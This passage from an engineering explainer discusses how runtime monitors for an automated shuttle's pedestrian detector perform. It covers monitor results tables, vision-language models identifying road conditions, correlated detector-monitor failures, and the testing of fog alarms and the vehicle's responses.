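- The out-of-model-scope monitor uses numbers from inside the detector, just before its final output. It learns which ranges these numbers fall into when the detector is right, and rejects an image if they fall outside those ranges.

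The results below are percentages of all test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all images to do so. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, compared with 8.2% if the same share had been rejected at random. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the three monitors accepted. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance, since the detector was wrong on 38% of the images that monitor rejected. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

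This scoring method understates how well the ODD monitor checks conditions. The monitor applied written limits to exact position records, so it correctly identified every image as inside or outside the landing cone. The 15.9% in the table are images outside the cone that the detector still got right. Rejecting them reduces availability, but calling them false alarms would mean judging the conditions by the model's success. The monitor's low score shows that the edge of the cone is only weakly related to where this detector fails.

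In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the images in five ways, at three strengths each. They left the position records unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect any difference. The results for artificial fog were:

| Fog | Detector wrong | Images rejected, out-of-distribution monitor | Images rejected, out-of-model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 10.6% |
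| Light | 24.2% | 40.0% | 12.6% |
| Medium | 26.1% | 78.6% | 14.3% |
| Heavy | 29.3% | 94.7% | 17.0% |

The out-of-distribution monitor recognised heavy fog well, but the out-of-model-scope monitor barely reacted to it and caught only 27% of the detector's errors in the fog. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied to the detector is more sensitive to anything that disturbs the detector. They recommend filtering out unfamiliar images first and using the out-of-model-scope monitor on the rest.

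The out-of-distribution monitor measures only four properties, so it misses some abnormal conditions. With a medium amount of "frosted" blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, but the monitor rejected 19.4%, almost the same share as when the images were clean. More elaborate monitors might do better, but Christensen and colleagues noted that one built on a neural network would need its own safety assurance. Rules learned from a detector's past errors are not an easy alternative either, because the ones Salvi and colleagues tested caught only about 4% of errors.

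### Asking a vision-language model to name the conditions

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. Engineers could add a new condition to a monitor built on such a model by adding it to a list, without training a new detector. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested how well this works with 232 concepts, based on ISO 34503 with their own additions. The concepts cover road markings, signs, scenery, weather, and hazards such as signs that are hard to read.

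They collected ten images of each concept, 2,320 in all, and gave each image one label. A model succeeded if it named that label. This measures recall, the share of labelled conditions that the model finds, but not false alarms, because an image might also show conditions that nobody had labelled.

Recall depended heavily on how the question was asked. Given a plain list of all 232 concepts, GPT-4o found 40% of the labels. When the researchers divided the list among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs, and gave each expert detailed reasoning steps, the model found 73%. Asking it to reconsider its answers reduced recall to 36%. Asking it to identify the street type first, and then only the conditions that fit that type, reduced recall to 22%, because an early mistake affected everything that followed.

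| Model | All 232 concepts | Weather only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 77% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 32% |

The weather results come from only 12 concepts, or 120 images, so Maverick's lead over GPT-4o amounts to about six images.

Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 73% too low for a vehicle to rely on such a model alone, but high enough to help people audit a route in advance. Newer models may well do better than these, but the test was easier than the shuttle's task because people had chosen images that showed each condition unambiguously, mostly in daylight. The shuttle's monitor would have to recognise haze at night from a picture in which little is visible.

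A second test, on street images with simpler categories, did measure false reports. Gemini found 97.7% of the labelled objects, but 29% of its reports were wrong. GPT-4o found 92.2%, and 18% of its reports were wrong. Ünal and colleagues point out that a false report can make a vehicle stop unnecessarily, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

Even a model that always recognised fog would not replace the visibility sensors, because the shuttle's limit is 100 m and visibility in fog could be 150 m or 50 m. A vision-language model would be more useful for conditions that no simple instrument can measure, such as worn road markings or a sign covered in snow.

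### When the detector and the monitor fail together

Suppose that 1% of the shuttle's encounters with pedestrians take place in abnormal conditions. In those conditions, the detector misses 20% of people and the monitor overlooks 10% of cases. In 100,000 encounters, 1,000 are therefore abnormal, the detector misses 200 people in them, and the monitor gives no alarm in 100 of them. The number of people missed without an alarm depends on how these failures overlap:

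- if the failures are independent: 1% × 20% × 10% = 0.02%, or 20 people
- if the detector fails in every case the monitor overlooks: 1% × 10% × 100% = 0.1%, or 100 people

Testing the detector and the monitor separately would give the same results in both situations. The difference between the situations matters because the safety analysis allows the shuttle to miss only 0.1% of pedestrians. In the worse situation, misses in abnormal conditions alone would reach that limit.

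The failures don't have to be perfectly correlated for this to happen. By the formula used earlier for errors shared with the reference truth, the share of abnormal encounters in which both fail is

0.2 × 0.1 + *ρ* × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.02 + 0.12*ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation. With the value of 0.6 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between image classifiers, the result is 9.2%, or 92 people. A monitor may be less closely related to the detector than one classifier is to another, but the shuttle's makers would have to measure this.

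As with the reference truth, a less accurate monitor may be the better choice. If a monitor overlooks 10% of abnormal cases, independently of the detector's failures, 20 people are missed without an alarm. That number rises to 50 with a monitor that overlooks only 5%, if everything it overlooks is a case where the detector also fails.

Sensors that share no parts or software with the camera can still miss fog in the same encounters where the detector misses people. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 abnormal encounters happen in fog that covers the whole route, and 100 in fog that forms only by the river. The sensors at the stops detect all of the widespread fog and none of the river fog. If the river fog is thicker, the detector might miss 60 of the 100 people there and 140 of the other 900. The shuttle then misses 60 people without an alarm, three times as many as if the two kinds of miss were independent.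 A third sensor by the river would help more than better sensors at the stops.

To measure the dependence, the makers can record the detector's results in every abnormal encounter, whether or not there was an alarm, and compare its miss rate in the encounters the monitor overlooked with its miss rate in the rest. In a test of 300 abnormal encounters, the monitor would overlook about 30. The detector should miss about six of those 30 people if the failures are independent, so missing 25 would show that the monitor and detector tend to fail in the same encounters.

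### Testing the monitor

Testing a monitor requires a separate reference truth, a record of the actual conditions. To test the shuttle's visibility monitor, the makers could place extra sensors along the route, including by the river, and compare their readings with the monitor's alarms. They shouldn't judge an alarm by whether the detector then missed someone, because that shows how well the monitor predicts errors, not whether it recognises fog. How well it predicts errors is worth reporting separately.

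Each episode of fog counts as one test, because readings from the same foggy evening are closely related. By the same calculation as for pedestrians, if the monitor raises an alarm in all of 29 independent episodes, the makers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of such episodes. On a route with ten foggy days a year, collecting 29 episodes could take three winters, so the makers would probably need a fog chamber as well.

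They should report missed and false alarms for each condition, as in this illustrative table:

| Light | Episodes of fog | Episodes overlooked | Hours without fog | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 40 | 1 | 500 | 10 |
| Dusk | 30 | 2 | 100 | 6 |
| Night | 20 | 7 | 200 | 1 |

The monitor missed 10 of 90 episodes overall (11%), but it missed 35% of those at night. It would appear to work best at night if judged only by its false alarms.

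When abnormal conditions are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 encounters are abnormal, and the monitor gives an alarm in 90% of the abnormal encounters and 5% of the normal ones. It will give 900 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones, so about 85% of its alarms will be false. Operators and drivers may learn to ignore the alarms, and makers may be tempted to make them less noticeable or raise the threshold. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and how each change affected the number of missed detections.

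An alarm also has to come early enough. The shuttle's visibility sensors report a one-minute average. If visibility falls steadily from 200 m to 50 m in two minutes, it drops by 1.25 m every second, and the average is 30 seconds behind. When the average reaches the 100 m limit, the true visibility is already

100 − 30 × 1.25 = 62.5 m

By then the shuttle has driven 300 m in fog that was too thick. At that visibility, the coat from the earlier contrast calculation differs from its background by only about 5% at 30 m, and the camera needs 8%. The makers could set the alarm to sound at a visibility of about 150 m, which allows for the delay and the sensors' 10% error, but it would then also sound in some haze that the shuttle can handle.

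A human driver needs more time. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 109 m to stop if its driver reacts 1.5 s after an alert and then brakes at 7 m/s². The alert therefore has to come at least 3.6 s before the car would reach a stationary vehicle at that speed. A driver who is looking at a phone, or who doesn't realise what a yellow message means, will take longer. Testing only the software's reaction time would leave out the driver's delay.

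The last thing to test is what the vehicle does after an alarm. In the calculation above, the monitor flags between 100 and 180 of the 200 missed pedestrians, but the alarm protects them only if the shuttle responds safely. If the shuttle slows to 5 m/s and the makers keep the same 1.25 s margin, it has to detect people 12 m away. By the same contrast calculation, the camera can record people at that distance as long as visibility is at least about 39 m. In thicker fog, the shuttle would have to stop. The makers still need to test the detector itself at the lower speed.

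Stopping is also risky, because another vehicle might hit the shuttle from behind in the fog. The makers should choose stopping places in advance and test the whole sequence, from the first fog until the shuttle has stopped. They also need a rule for starting again, because if visibility wavers around 100 m, a shuttle that follows the limit exactly will keep slowing down and speeding up. Requiring visibility to stay above, say, 150 m for five minutes would prevent this.

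*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) uses the response to leaving the ODD as its example of a safety argument that engineers develop together with the vehicle and keep updating after its release. The shuttle's makers would likewise have to keep updating the assumption that 1% of encounters are abnormal. If the records from the first winter show 2%, the detector will miss twice as many people without an alarm, even though it and the monitor are working exactly as they did in the tests.
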